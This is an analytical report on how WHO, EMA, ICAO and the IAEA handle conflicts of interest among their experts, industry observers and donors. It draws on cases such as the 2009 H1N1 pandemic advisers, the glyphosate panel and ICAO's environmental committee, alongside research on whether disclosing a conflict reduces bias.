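EMA's approach is rigid but predictable, and an official who needs an expert cannot quietly relax the rule. It suits a regulator that usually assesses one medicine from one company at a time. A similar table would be harder to write for a climate report, whose findings affect almost every industry.

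### The secret advisers of the 2009 pandemic

In April 2009 WHO convened an Emergency Committee to advise Director-General Margaret Chan on the new H1N1 influenza virus, or swine flu. After consulting it, Chan declared a pandemic on 11 June. The declaration activated governments' contracts to buy vaccines, so it was worth a great deal of money to the manufacturers. WHO collected declarations of interest from the committee's members but kept them secret, along with every member's name except that of the chair, John Mackenzie.

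WHO said that secrecy protected the advisers from outside pressure. Mackenzie agreed in IP-Watch's *Committee examines undue influence coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010), arguing that companies could not approach people whose names they did not know, and reported no approaches from companies. But influenza research is a small field. For *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (2010), an investigation for the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Cohen and Carter contacted about 15 influenza specialists on WHO's roster of experts and confirmed three committee members. A drug company with contacts in the field could probably have done at least as well, so the secrecy probably hid the advisers from the public more reliably than from the industry.

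Cohen and Carter also examined WHO's 2004 guidelines on vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic, which advised countries considering antivirals to stockpile them. Fred Hayden, who wrote the section on antivirals, confirmed that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consulting at the time. Hayden said that participants in the meeting behind the guidelines had filled in declarations of interest, but WHO published the guidelines without disclosing any conflicts and later refused to release the forms. WHO did publish summaries of declared interests for its permanent vaccine advisory group, so it was not consistently secretive.

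WHO finally named the Emergency Committee's members in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists relevant interests for five of the 14 members and for one outside adviser:

- Arnold Monto had consulted for five drug companies, for less than US$10,000 each, and Monto's research unit had received a grant from a vaccine maker.
- Nancy Cox, John Wood and Maria Zambon worked at public institutes whose influenza research received money from vaccine makers or their trade federation.
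- Claude Thibeault was a medical consultant to the airlines' trade association, which had an interest in any advice on travel.
- Neil Ferguson, the outside adviser, had consulted for three drug companies until 2007.

WHO concluded that none of these interests justified even partial exclusion. This conclusion is easier to accept for the public laboratories, which had to work with manufacturers to develop and test vaccines, than for Monto's personal consulting.

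Several inquiries followed. *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, criticised "grave shortcomings" in transparency. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), by a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg of the US Institute of Medicine, was more favourable. After interviewing staff, advisers and companies and reading internal documents, the committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. It also found that WHO had not rushed to declare the pandemic, but had waited until the virus was undeniably spreading in communities in several regions.

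But Fineberg's committee criticised WHO for keeping the names secret, which it said had "paradoxically fed suspicions that the Organization had something to hide". It also criticised WHO for handling the advisers' potential conflicts too late and for lacking robust and open procedures to manage them.

The finding on commercial influence deserves some weight because the committee had much better access than WHO's critics, but the committee was not entirely independent. Cohen and Carter pointed out that 13 of its 29 original members came from the same roster as the Emergency Committee. Two of them, Mackenzie and Anthony Evans, had served on the Emergency Committee, although both resigned before the review ended. Interviews and documents also could not easily reveal unconscious bias, since an expert who has worked with vaccine makers for years may sincerely overrate vaccines.

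Fineberg's committee recommended that WHO publish the names and relevant ties of proposed members, and let the public comment while the members served a probationary period. It also asked for an ethics officer and clear standards on when a conflict should disqualify someone. WHO's guidelines now provide for public comment and involve an ethics office, but they still leave disqualification to case-by-case judgement.

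### The glyphosate panel

The next controversy concerned the weedkiller glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup. In 2015 WHO's cancer agency classified it as a probable cause of cancer in humans. In May 2016 a panel of experts on pesticide residues, which WHO runs jointly with FAO, held a special session and concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet (FAO/WHO, *Pesticide residues in food 2016*, 2016).

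The two conclusions do not necessarily conflict. WHO explained in BakeryandSnacks' *Glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer* (2016) that the cancer agency identifies potential hazards, while the residues panel estimates the risk from actual exposure. But critics soon questioned the panel's independence.

Alan Boobis, one of the panel's two chairs, held a senior post at the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research organisation that companies help fund. Neslen (2016) reported in *UN/WHO Panel In Conflict Of Interest Row Over Glyphosate Cancer Risk* that in 2012 ILSI received US$500,000 from Monsanto and US$528,500 from CropLife International, a trade group that represents Monsanto and other pesticide makers. Angelo Moretto, who helped revise the panel's drafts as its rapporteur, also sat on the board of an ILSI institute. Greenpeace's *Industry ties raise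 questions about UN body assessing glyphosate cancer risk* argued that these ties cast doubt on the panel's advice.

In a later declaration to the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, Boobis described the ILSI posts as unpaid. Before the session, WHO told campaigners that the panel followed the same conflict-of-interest rules as the cancer agency and that the panel's own secretariat assessed the forms. Afterwards, on its *Food safety* question-and-answer page, WHO called the process "rigorous" and said the experts had agreed their recommendations unanimously.

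This does not explain why Boobis could chair the session. WHO's guidelines tell staff to ensure that a chair has no real or perceived conflict, and a reasonable person could perceive one in a chair who helped govern an institute that Monsanto funded. He may have been able to chair partly because the experts elected the chairs from among themselves. After clearing Boobis as a member, the secretariat would have had to check again before the vote or tell the experts whom they could not choose.

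ILSI's nonprofit status may also have mattered. When WHO screens organisations, it can treat a nonprofit as a company if companies influence it strongly enough, but its guidelines for experts contain no similar rule. EMA's tables could also miss a tie to a group like ILSI, because they cover unpaid advice to a company but treat a nonprofit as a company only in limited circumstances, such as when a drug company controls it. The climate panel's form is better on this point because it has a specific question about seats on the boards of nonprofits.

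None of this proves that the panel was wrong about glyphosate. The European Chemicals Agency also decided in 2017 not to classify it as a carcinogen, which suggests that two experts' ties to ILSI did not determine the answer. But regulators in different countries often read the same studies, and companies can influence those too. Science Media Centre NZ's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* covers a journal's retraction of an influential 2000 review of glyphosate's safety. One researcher it quotes argued that such reviews exposed regulators worldwide to corporate influence. The researcher added that a 2013 successor, which Monsanto ghostwrote according to *Le Monde*, was still in the literature. But another researcher, Melanie Kah, said that regulators examine hundreds of experimental studies in detail. Even a committee whose members had no industry ties would need to check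 who wrote and paid for the studies it reviews.

### Whether disclosure reduces bias

WHO's guidelines claim only that disclosure helps others judge an adviser's views more critically. Psychologists have tested this claim, with some discouraging results.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Other students advised them, after examining the jars closely and learning that each held between US$10 and US$30. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only one of these groups disclosed this to the estimators.

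On average, advisers with no conflict suggested US$16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict US$20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict US$24.16. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than estimators who did not know about it. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers who disclosed a conflict may have exaggerated more because they felt free to mislead people who had been warned, and because they expected their advice to be discounted.

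The same three researchers found a similar effect in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), where advisers helped people estimate house prices. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. Under WHO's guidelines, the chair reads out a summary of everyone's interests, so the disclosure comes from someone other than the adviser.

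Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them. Advisers who expected to disclose the incentive were more likely to turn it down, which made their advice less biased. Publishing declarations may therefore help mainly by discouraging scientists from accepting companies' consulting fees.

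Unlike the pair of students with a jar, members of a WHO committee know the subject, can challenge one another and have reputations to protect. A trial at a medical journal comes closer to these conditions. In *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned which expert reviewers would see the authors' declarations. Across 3,041 reviews of 1,480 manuscripts, seeing the declarations made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings. Disclosure should make experts more critical, and here it did not, though it did not make them more biased either.

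The evidence supports publishing declarations as a deterrent and as a way for outsiders to check a committee's membership. It gives WHO little reason to let an adviser with a large conflict help decide a guideline merely because the other members know about the conflict. Fineberg told Cohen and Carter in an interview that, for expert judgement that influences policy, "revealing is not enough".

### How complete the declarations are

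All these systems depend on advisers filling in the form correctly. EMA compares each new expert's declaration with the expert's CV, and in 2025 it found errors in 46 of 934, or 4.9%. Fifteen experts had left out a recent job, consultancy or trial that appeared on their CV. Another 14 had not declared their link to a research organisation, which the new policy had only just required, and ten had declared something they did not need to. The other seven had made mistakes such as giving wrong dates.

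EMA also checked a random sample of 225 committee members and other experts after their meetings. It recorded 23 problems, 17 of them inconsistencies between an expert's declaration and CV or between versions of the declaration. None had led to an expert taking part in a discussion that a competing interest should have kept them out of.

These figures are reassuring, but EMA was auditing itself, and comparing a declaration with a CV cannot reveal a tie that the expert left out of both. EMA investigated two such omissions in 2025 after learning of them in other ways. One expert had financial interests incompatible with the agency's work, and the other was consulting for a drug company. EMA decided that neither had concealed the tie deliberately or through gross negligence. The first gave up the interests, and the second stopped working for EMA.

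Company payment records provide a stricter test. *Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (Okike and colleagues, 2009) compared payments published by five makers of artificial hips and knees with what doctors had declared for a large orthopaedic conference. The doctors had disclosed 245 of 344 payments (71%), and 79% of those directly related to their work at the conference. Conference speakers may take less care than members of a WHO committee, so the same rate may not apply there.

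WHO has no comparable source for most of its advisers, because many countries do not require companies to publish their payments. Its staff can search the internet and compare earlier declarations, and the public can send in information. *Reporting of declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) examined how WHO's guidelines since 2007 had reported declarations, the management of conflicts, and funding, and concluded that there was still room for improvement. Poor reporting matters even if WHO handled every case well, because readers cannot tell a committee with no conflicts from one whose conflicts WHO failed to mention.

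### The experts that strict rules exclude

Karl Nicholson, an influenza specialist who had received fees from drug companies, told Cohen and Carter that excluding experts with industry ties could deprive WHO of important new information. When EMA consulted on its stricter policy, EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, supported the aim of balancing impartiality with expertise and stressed the importance of expertise in scientific assessment (EFPIA, 2024). EFPIA also has an interest in keeping experts who know its members on the committees.

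EMA's experience suggests that the loss can be small. When the new policy took effect in 2025, only four members of its committees and other groups had an interest incompatible with membership, and all four gave it up to stay. EMA had 5,276 medicines experts on its list at the end of that year. But the four cases include only existing members, so they do not show how many specialists never sought a place because they did not want to give up their consulting work.

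Patients have a stronger complaint than the companies. EFA (2025), a European patients' organisation, warned that the new rules could exclude patient representatives just for advising companies on patients' needs. Few patients have the time and knowledge for this work, so companies and regulators often seek out the same people. A patient who once told a company that its inhaler was hard to open is also much less likely to bias a committee than a consultant who helped plan the product's launch.

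A committee can often get an expert's knowledge without giving the expert a say in the decision. Barbara Mintzes, a Canadian researcher on drug promotion, suggested to Cohen and Carter that WHO consult experts with industry ties but keep them off the committees that decide. EMA does this with "expert witnesses", who can give written or spoken evidence. They attend the meeting only while the company is also present, and the company can question them too. They leave before the committee discusses the evidence.

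This arrangement works well when the expert has facts to report, such as how patients reacted to a drug, but less well when the committee needs help interpreting them, because members may think of important questions only after the witness has left. They could send further questions in writing and publish the answers, which would take longer but keep the witness out of the decision. EMA plans to monitor its use of expert witnesses and its access to expertise.

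WHO's guidelines advise staff to start with a large pool of candidates and aim for a majority with no conflicts. That is realistic for asthma, which thousands of doctors treat. In a field where a few companies employ most of the specialists, there might be too few independent experts to fill a committee, or they might know too little to question a witness properly.

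## What ICAO asks of industry participants and experts

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for international flights. It has less choice of experts than WHO does when looking for an asthma specialist, because the companies that build, buy and operate a cockpit warning system hold much of the knowledge about how it behaves. ICAO therefore lets industry bodies nominate people to the groups that draft its standards, and tells those people not to represent their nominators' interests.

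### Commissioners, panel members and observers

Panels of specialists draft most of ICAO's technical standards, the Air Navigation Commission reviews them, and the Council of 36 member states adopts them. Council members represent their governments, but members of the panels and the Commission are supposed to be independent.

The Commission has 19 members, whom governments nominate and the Council appoints for three years. ICAO says they "act independently" in the interest of civil aviation as a whole and do not represent any state or region. It publishes their names and the states that nominated them, but its October 2026 list does not include their employers, past jobs or financial interests, such as airline shares.

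Panel members have a similar duty. Perks (2025), in *IFATCA's contribution to ICAO*, quotes the rule that they take part "in their personal, expert capacity", not as representatives of whoever nominated them. Perks is the nominee of IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, on the panel that sets safe distances between aircraft. Industry nominees have the same say in a panel's decisions as government nominees, and they can lead the panel. One panel elected an IFATCA nominee as its chair in 2021, which Perks describes as rare for an industry representative. WHO, by contrast, does not let a company's employees help formulate advice.

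Suppose a manufacturers' association nominates an engineer to the panel on collision-avoidance systems, and the panel considers a standard that would force the engineer's employer to redesign its equipment. Under the personal-capacity rule, the engineer should support the standard if it is the safest option, but still depends on that employer for a salary and a career. The rule governs the engineer's conduct but does not remove the conflict of interest or reveal it. It also depends on the engineer's motives, which the National Academies committee thought outsiders could rarely establish.

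At least one nominating body describes the panels quite differently. In a promotional brochure, CANSO (2020), the association of companies and agencies that run air traffic control, told its members that taking part in ICAO panels lets them "represent the views of the industry". CANSO's nominees may well behave more independently than this suggests, but a body that advertises panel seats as a way to represent industry is unlikely to remind its nominees that they are there as individuals.

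This rule does not apply to observers on the Commission. IFATCA's *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* lists eight industry bodies with observer seats, including those for airlines, airports, manufacturers, pilots and controllers. Perks makes clear that these observers do not serve independently. This is arguably more honest, because everyone knows whom an observer speaks for. WHO exempts industry spokespeople from declaring interests for the same reason.

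ICAO has strong reasons to include industry participants and outside experts. Its 19 commissioners are responsible for 17 of the 19 annexes to the aviation treaty, on subjects from runway design to meteorology, and could not master all of these subjects themselves. The panels exist partly to make sure that standards will be what ICAO calls "effective and practical for end-users". The industry bodies also have different interests. An airline that wants aircraft to fly closer together, to save time and fuel, may have to persuade the controllers who would have to keep them apart. These differences give a panel some protection against any one company's view, but not against a view that the whole industry shares.

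### Who has to disclose their interests

ICAO does have a financial disclosure programme, but it is aimed at other people. The programme belongs to ICAO's Framework on Ethics, which took effect in 2012 and sets standards of conduct for ICAO's personnel. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Ethics Office for 2025* (2026) lists who must file each year:

- staff at director level and above
- officials who authorise spending, and anyone who handles procurement or ICAO's investments
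- people who work on safety and security audits, and officers who manage field operations
- anyone who helps check outside partners, including consultants, interns and staff on loan

In 2025 all 265 people required to file financial disclosures did so, including the Council's president and ICAO's Secretary General. The Ethics Office found no conflict that needed further action. Although an employee who buys ICAO's computers must disclose financial interests every year, the programme does not require this of commissioners or panel members, such as an engineer who helps write the collision-avoidance standard.

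The panels may have a separate disclosure rule. If so, it is probably in ICAO's *Directives for Panels of the Air Navigation Commission* (2024), which ICAO sells for US$30. A parallel set of rules, ICAO's *Directives for Panels of the Air Transport Committee* (2021), has chapters on membership, the function of members and the obligations of the bodies that nominate them, but none on conflicts of interest. The membership chapter could easily include a rule on declarations, however. ICAO's public pages on the Commission and its panels mention neither declarations nor recusal. WHO, the climate panel and the European Medicines Agency all publish their rules for experts free of charge, so it is odd that ICAO charges for the document most likely to show how it protects its safety standards from bias.

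| Who | Whom they are meant to serve | On ICAO's list for financial disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | Their governments | No, apart from the president |
| Commissioners | Civil aviation as a whole | No |
| Panel members | Nobody: they serve in a personal capacity | No |
| Industry observers on the Commission | Their own organisations | No |
| ICAO personnel in certain roles | ICAO | Yes |

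In 2025 the ICAO Council approved a code of conduct on preventing harassment and asked its governance committee to keep exploring a broader code for the staff of national delegations, which would cover their dealings with ICAO's secretariat. Nothing in the Ethics Office's description suggests that the broader code would require delegates to disclose a job with a company.

ICAO's rules have gaps even for its own staff. Questions to the Ethics Office about gifts rose from 16 in 2024 to 29 in 2025, and the office asked for clear rules on accepting outside gifts and hospitality. The office also lost about 75% of the extra funds it had received in earlier years. Its two temporary consultants left, and the ethics adviser worked alone for several months, so the disclosure exercise started late.

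### Company money, sponsorship and partnerships

Under ICAO's resource mobilization policy (2024), fundraising must not create risks such as actual or apparent conflicts of interest, "undue influence on standard setting" or favouritism towards particular organisations. The policy lists airlines and the makers of airframes, engines and avionics among those who may contribute to ICAO's voluntary funds. Private donations must go through due diligence, and ICAO must refuse any that come with conditions incompatible with its purposes.

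WHO bans company money for normative work. ICAO's policy sets a general principle instead, so someone has to judge whether a particular gift would amount to undue influence. If an avionics maker offered to pay for a study of cockpit warnings that a panel would use, ICAO officials would have to decide how much the study might bias the standard. The maker could ask ICAO to spend the gift on the study, because the policy allows "specified" contributions, though ICAO encourages donors to let it choose how to spend their money. ICAO also directs fundraising towards assistance projects and other work outside its regular budget, which should keep much of the money away from standard-setting.

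The policy has two large exceptions. It does not cover contributions in kind, such as free software or the loan of an employee. The Ethics Office's list shows that ICAO uses staff on loan and unpaid "gratis personnel", some of whom must disclose their finances. But neither the list nor the fundraising policy has a ban like WHO's on secondments from companies. The policy also excludes "revenue-generating activities" without defining them, so it is unclear whether it applies when a company sponsors an event. The oil company Saudi Aramco and the airline Etihad have sponsored ICAO meetings, according to RNA News' *Industry influence over UN aviation body ‘extremely concerning’*.

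ICAO reports to the Council on its voluntary funds and to donors on the projects they chose to support. The policy does not require ICAO to publish donors' names.

Another policy governs ICAO's dealings with outside organisations in general. Colombia prompted it by asking the ICAO Assembly for principles to prevent conflicts of interest when ICAO endorses outside bodies or signs agreements with them. The Council approved a policy and agreed to publish a list of the agreements in force, as ICAO (2014) recorded in its annual report. The policy includes a framework for due diligence and is ICAO's closest equivalent to WHO's FENSA.

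ICAO issued instructions for staff in November 2024, but the Ethics Office found that they lacked effective tools and clear criteria for the people doing due diligence and risk assessment. A year later, the office saw limited progress. It also reported no major problems, so the weakness may not have done any harm yet. But without clear criteria, officials will find it hard to refuse an offer from a generous manufacturer and even harder to explain the refusal.

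Under its innovation policy, ICAO (2025) also plans regular sessions where industry leaders will give the Council "strategic advice and recommendations on innovation in aviation". ICAO has good reason to want this advice, since its standards can lag behind new kinds of aircraft. The policy on outside organisations applies to these sessions too. However, the innovation policy does not require ICAO to publish the companies' recommendations, or to seek the same advice from passengers or independent researchers.

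### Who attends the environmental committee

Safety standards have drawn few complaints about industry influence, perhaps because airlines and manufacturers lose a great deal when aircraft crash. Climate rules are different, because weak ones can save an airline money. ICAO's Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection drafts these rules for the Council, including those for CORSIA, a scheme in which airlines buy carbon credits to offset some of their emissions.

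The think tank InfluenceMap, which also studied business representatives at the shipping agency IMO, has examined this committee twice. Its first analysis, *Climate Negotiations at UN’s Aviation Agency at Risk of ‘Capture’ by Industry* (2022), covered the committee's meetings since the 2015 Paris Agreement. More than 30% of delegates directly represented the aviation or fossil fuel industries, and they outnumbered environmental delegates by more than seven to one.

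The update, InfluenceMap's *Industry Influence on Aviation Hits Cruising Altitude* (2025), added the February 2025 meeting. Corporate representatives made up 34% of delegates there, and industry delegates outnumbered environmental ones by 14 to one, up from ten to one in 2022 and seven to one in 2019. Over the four full meetings since the Paris Agreement, industry's share averaged about 31%, according to InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025).

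Industry's share has grown much less than the ratio suggests. The Guardian's *Revealed* gives InfluenceMap's figures for 2022 as 125 industry delegates out of 439, or 29%. At ten to one, there were only about a dozen environmental delegates, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot. The ratio also counts only delegates from environmental groups, not officials from environment ministries, who may argue for much the same things.

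ICAO's admission policy accounts for part of the imbalance. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2022) points out that the committee admits seven industry groups but only one environmental group, the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation (ICSA), which is made up of several organisations. IMO admits at least five environmental groups to its climate talks. ICAO could improve the balance without excluding any companies by letting more environmental groups apply.

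More seriously, InfluenceMap identified eight state delegates at the 2025 meeting who were working for the aviation or fossil fuel industries at the time. Its 2022 report found more than 20, but across several meetings, so the two figures do not show a fall.

The official report of the 2025 meeting lists those who attended without naming their companies, so InfluenceMap had to look up registered delegates on LinkedIn to find out where some of them worked. It also found numerous aviation and fossil fuel employees in the committee's working groups, which do the research behind its proposals. The true number could be higher or lower than InfluenceMap's, because a profile may be out of date or belong to someone else with the same name, and delegates without a profile are missed. A think tank should not have to rely on a networking site to find out who employs the people negotiating a UN agency's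 rules.

### What the committee keeps confidential

Delegates must sign non-disclosure agreements before attending the committee. The media cannot attend, and ICAO does not release the papers that governments and industry groups submit. It published the report of the February 2025 meeting in September, 11 days before the ICAO Assembly opened, with contributors' names removed. At IMO, by contrast, delegates sign no such agreement, and whoever submits a paper can choose to publish it.

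ICSA, a coalition that attends ICAO's meetings, wrote in *Public participation and access to information at the International Civil Aviation Organisation* (2019) that the agreements exposed observers in the technical groups to unlimited financial liability. A large manufacturer can bear that risk more easily than a small charity can, so a rule that looks neutral probably silences critics more than companies.

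ICSA also found that, under the general rules for the Council's standing committees, meetings are open unless they deal with matters such as security, salaries or disputes between states. But each committee sets its own working methods, and this one chose to close its meetings. The directives that govern it are not public either. ICAO sends draft standards to governments for comment, but the public sees neither the drafts nor the replies. In January 2016, ICAO turned away a delegation from the European Parliament that had asked to observe.

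InfluenceMap concludes that industry has "captured" ICAO's climate policy. Its main evidence is that ICAO's positions have repeatedly matched those of IATA, the airlines' trade association. IATA appears to have proposed a scheme similar to CORSIA and helped develop it. In 2020 IATA led efforts to change the scheme's baseline year, which reduced the amount of offsetting airlines might have to do. ICAO backed the change a few months later in similar language. Both organisations have also opposed environmental taxes on flying.

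This shows that IATA got much of what it wanted, but not that governments agreed because IATA asked. Air travel had collapsed in 2020 because of Covid-19, and many governments had their own reasons to spare their airlines extra costs. The minutes and submissions might show which governments held these views before IATA lobbied them. ICAO keeps those papers secret, so it cannot use them to rebut the charge.

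### ICAO's reply

Eco-Business' *UN aviation body pushes back on transparency, influence concerns on sustainability talks* reports an ICAO spokesperson's response to the 2022 analysis. The spokesperson said that only countries take decisions at ICAO meetings, while observers, including industry groups and UN environmental bodies, provide technical expertise. The spokesperson also said that InfluenceMap had not contacted ICAO before publishing, and that ICAO had a "robust" procedure for investigating concerns about its staff's neutrality.

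The spokesperson also said that ICAO is not told whether national representatives work for companies. This undermines the first part of the reply. If an airline employee sits on a government's delegation, the airline has a voice among the countries that decide, and ICAO does not know it. The neutrality of ICAO's staff doesn't address this problem, because these delegates are not ICAO staff. Governments may have good reasons for this. A small country might have nobody else who understands aircraft emissions. But the other delegations would probably want to know, and ICAO could ask for each delegate's employer on the registration form.

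The spokesperson argued that non-disclosure agreements are "not unusual" in standard-setting, because experts need to discuss privileged technical information freely. An engine maker is unlikely to share test data on an unreleased engine if a rival can read it, and the committee would write worse standards without the data. That justifies keeping the data confidential, but it does not justify hiding the names of delegates' employers or a trade association's views on taxation. One delegate similarly told The Guardian that some technical details might be commercially sensitive, but that secrecy should not be "a general rule that governs everything".

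Some committee members also appear uncomfortable. At the 2025 meeting, at least one urged more transparency, and members proposed a temporary group to discuss governance.

### Conflicts of interest in accident investigations

ICAO takes conflicts of interest inside governments seriously. In 2015 its Legal Committee noted that such conflicts were common in civil aviation and that every state needed rules for handling them, according to ICAO's *General Work Programme of the Legal Committee*. The secretariat then compiled the existing provisions from three annexes to the aviation treaty and more than a dozen manuals, according to ICAO's *Guidance on conflicts of interest*. These provisions covered safety, security, air transport policy and accident investigation.

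Accident investigations show why states need such rules. Suppose an airliner crashes after an air traffic controller gives the wrong instruction, and the government that employs the controller also runs the investigation. The government could owe compensation if the investigators blame the controller, so the victims' families have reason to doubt a report that blames the pilots, even if the investigators are honest.

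In 2026 ICAO amended its rules to address conflicts of interest in these investigations. The amendment applies to investigations that states carry out and places no duty on members of ICAO's own panels and committees. A government investigator and an engineer who drafts a standard can face the same problem, since each may have to reach a conclusion that costs an employer money. ICAO has not publicly explained why it relies on the good intentions of engineers but not those of investigators.

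## What the IAEA asks, and how the four systems compare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has two roles that can conflict. Under its founding treaty, the Statute, it both promotes nuclear energy and sets safety standards for it. A government has a similar problem when it investigates a plane crash that its own air traffic controller may have caused.

### Promoting nuclear energy and making it safe

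Article II of the IAEA's Statute commits it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". Article III lets it support research and practical uses, including electricity generation, and write safety standards. These aims can conflict when a safety measure makes nuclear power more expensive. If a new standard called for thicker containment walls, fewer countries might be able to afford a reactor, which would make the IAEA's promotional work harder. The conflict is institutional, since it would exist even if no employee owned shares in a nuclear company.

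The IAEA assigns promotion and safety standards to separate departments. On 1 January 1996 it created a Department of Nuclear Safety to organise the preparation and review of standards, according to an IAEA article on the change. It also introduced a single drafting process for all subjects because, according to slides from IAEA (2024), subject areas had followed different procedures and produced some incompatible standards. The new process was therefore meant at least partly to make standards consistent, rather than to make them independent of the promoters.

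A separate Department of Nuclear Energy helps countries plan and run nuclear power programmes. Both departments answer to the Director General, who also appoints the members of the top safety standards body and campaigns for nuclear power. In an IAEA announcement, Director General Rafael Grossi called the agency's agreement with the World Bank "yet another sign of the world's return to realism on nuclear power" and said it opened the door for private investors to consider nuclear energy.

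Critics think the IAEA is too close to the industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Iouli Andreev, who had helped clean up after Chernobyl, told Reuters that the agency depended on the nuclear industry and so could not do its job properly. The United States had already rejected the same combination of roles at home in 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In its 2006 safety principles, the IAEA itself tells governments that each country needs "an independent regulatory body".

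Unlike a national regulator, the IAEA cannot license a reactor or shut one down. Its safety standards apply to its own operations and to projects that use its help, but countries otherwise choose whether to follow them. The best defence of the dual mandate is that promotional work gives the agency some influence over safety that it would otherwise lack, because a country that wants its help with a nuclear project has to accept its standards.

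Grossi offers a different defence in *The Nuclear Saves Partnerships*, arguing that the IAEA is much more than a watchdog and that nuclear techniques help treat cancer, develop crops and track diseases. Niger, for example, opened its first radiotherapy centre in July 2020, partly with the agency's help. These are real benefits, but the difficult cases concern power reactors, where the IAEA writes the safety standards for a product it also encourages countries to consider.

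### Who has to declare an interest

IAEA staff may not take instructions from any government or other outside authority. Under the *Statut du personnel de l'Agence* (2002), the French version of the IAEA's staff regulations, they also need the Director General's prior consent to accept a gift, favour or payment from outside. The Director General should give consent only in exceptional cases.

Sukayri recorded in 2017 that the IAEA's definition of a conflict of interest included ties that only appear to interfere with an employee's work. Directors and more senior staff had to file a declaration of interest every year, as did designated staff in finance, procurement, human resources, legal work and internal oversight. In the declaration, employees affirmed that they had complied with the staff rules and the ethics policy, but they did not have to file the detailed financial statements that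 many UN bodies required.

Sukayri's list covered people who handle contracts more fully than it covered people who write standards. Under an IAEA drafting guide (2020), a technical officer draws up the proposal for a new standard and is responsible for preparing the draft. Under the list, that officer had to make a declaration only if they were also a director or worked in one of the designated areas. ICAO's list has a similar gap.

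The article in the 2002 staff regulations that allows secondments to the IAEA does not specify who may lend staff, so it would not stop a reactor maker from lending an engineer, although another rule might. Ordinary contracts run for at most five years. The IAEA can renew them, but many specialists will expect to need another job later, and the nuclear industry is an obvious place to find one.

Most of the people who approve the IAEA's safety standards are not IAEA staff. Five committees, covering nuclear safety, radiation, transport, waste and emergencies, review the drafts. Under the *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, any member state can nominate a senior representative to each committee, and that person is expected "to present a national view". Above the committees, the Commission on Safety Standards consists of senior officials from national regulators. Neither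 the committees' terms nor the *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards* contains a rule on declaring interests or on recusal. The IAEA may have such rules in another document, but no public version is readily available.

The International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the IAEA Director General, follows a different model. It has 11 to 18 members, according to an earlier version of its terms of reference. They serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or organisations. ICAO gives its panel members the same instruction, which does not reveal who pays the members of either group.

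Industry groups can attend the committees as observers. The IAEA considers them case by case under "established strategies and processes", which the committees' terms of reference do not describe. A membership list from IAEA (2025) names 13 observer organisations on the transport committee. Five of them represent businesses:

- the airlines' association IATA
- the World Nuclear Association, which represents the nuclear industry worldwide
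- the World Nuclear Transport Institute, for companies that ship nuclear material
- an association of companies that make radioactive sources
- the tantalum and niobium industry's association, whose members trade in ores that can be naturally radioactive

The other eight are mostly intergovernmental bodies, along with the standards organisation ISO and the international pilots' federation. No environmental group is on the list. The IAEA deserves some credit for publishing it, and its *Review committees* page also links to meeting reports. But the transport list shows only each member's name and country, so readers cannot tell which members are regulators and which are company employees.

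The IAEA can discipline anyone who breaks its staff rules. The agency says its whistle-blower policy requires staff to report misconduct and urges outsiders to do so, anonymously if they wish. Member states also review the work of the agency's ethics office. In May 2026 the European Union welcomed the office's training on harassment and ethics in laboratories, but its statement (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 4*, 2026) does not mention conflicts of interest with industry.

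### Money from nuclear companies

Under the IAEA's *Rules Regarding Voluntary Contributions to the Agency* (2004), the Director General may accept money, equipment and services from "non-governmental sources". A gift of money with conditions attached must fit a project or programme that the IAEA has already authorised. The gift must not commit the agency to spending it cannot afford, and the conditions must not hamper the work or conflict with the Statute. The Director General refers other offers to the Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees the agency, and periodically reports accepted gifts to the Board.

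None of these tests concerns what the donor stands to gain. The 2004 rules would allow a reactor maker to pay for work on a reactor safety standard as long as the work was already part of an authorised programme. WHO would have to refuse similar funding from a drug company. The requirement to respect the Statute offers little protection here, because promoting nuclear energy is one of the Statute's aims.

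The IAEA may apply stricter guidelines to partnerships, but no current version is easy to find publicly. An older paper by one of its lawyers, *The IAEA's Legal Framework for Public and Private Partnerships* (Khalil, 2009), gives some idea of which risks worried the agency. Khalil warned that agreements with states and intergovernmental bodies must not give them influence over the IAEA's decisions. With companies, Khalil was more concerned about fair competition for contracts and about partners using the IAEA's name to endorse a product. Khalil also listed wider participation in developing "norms and standards" among the benefits the agency sought from partnerships, though this is the work that WHO protects most strictly from companies.

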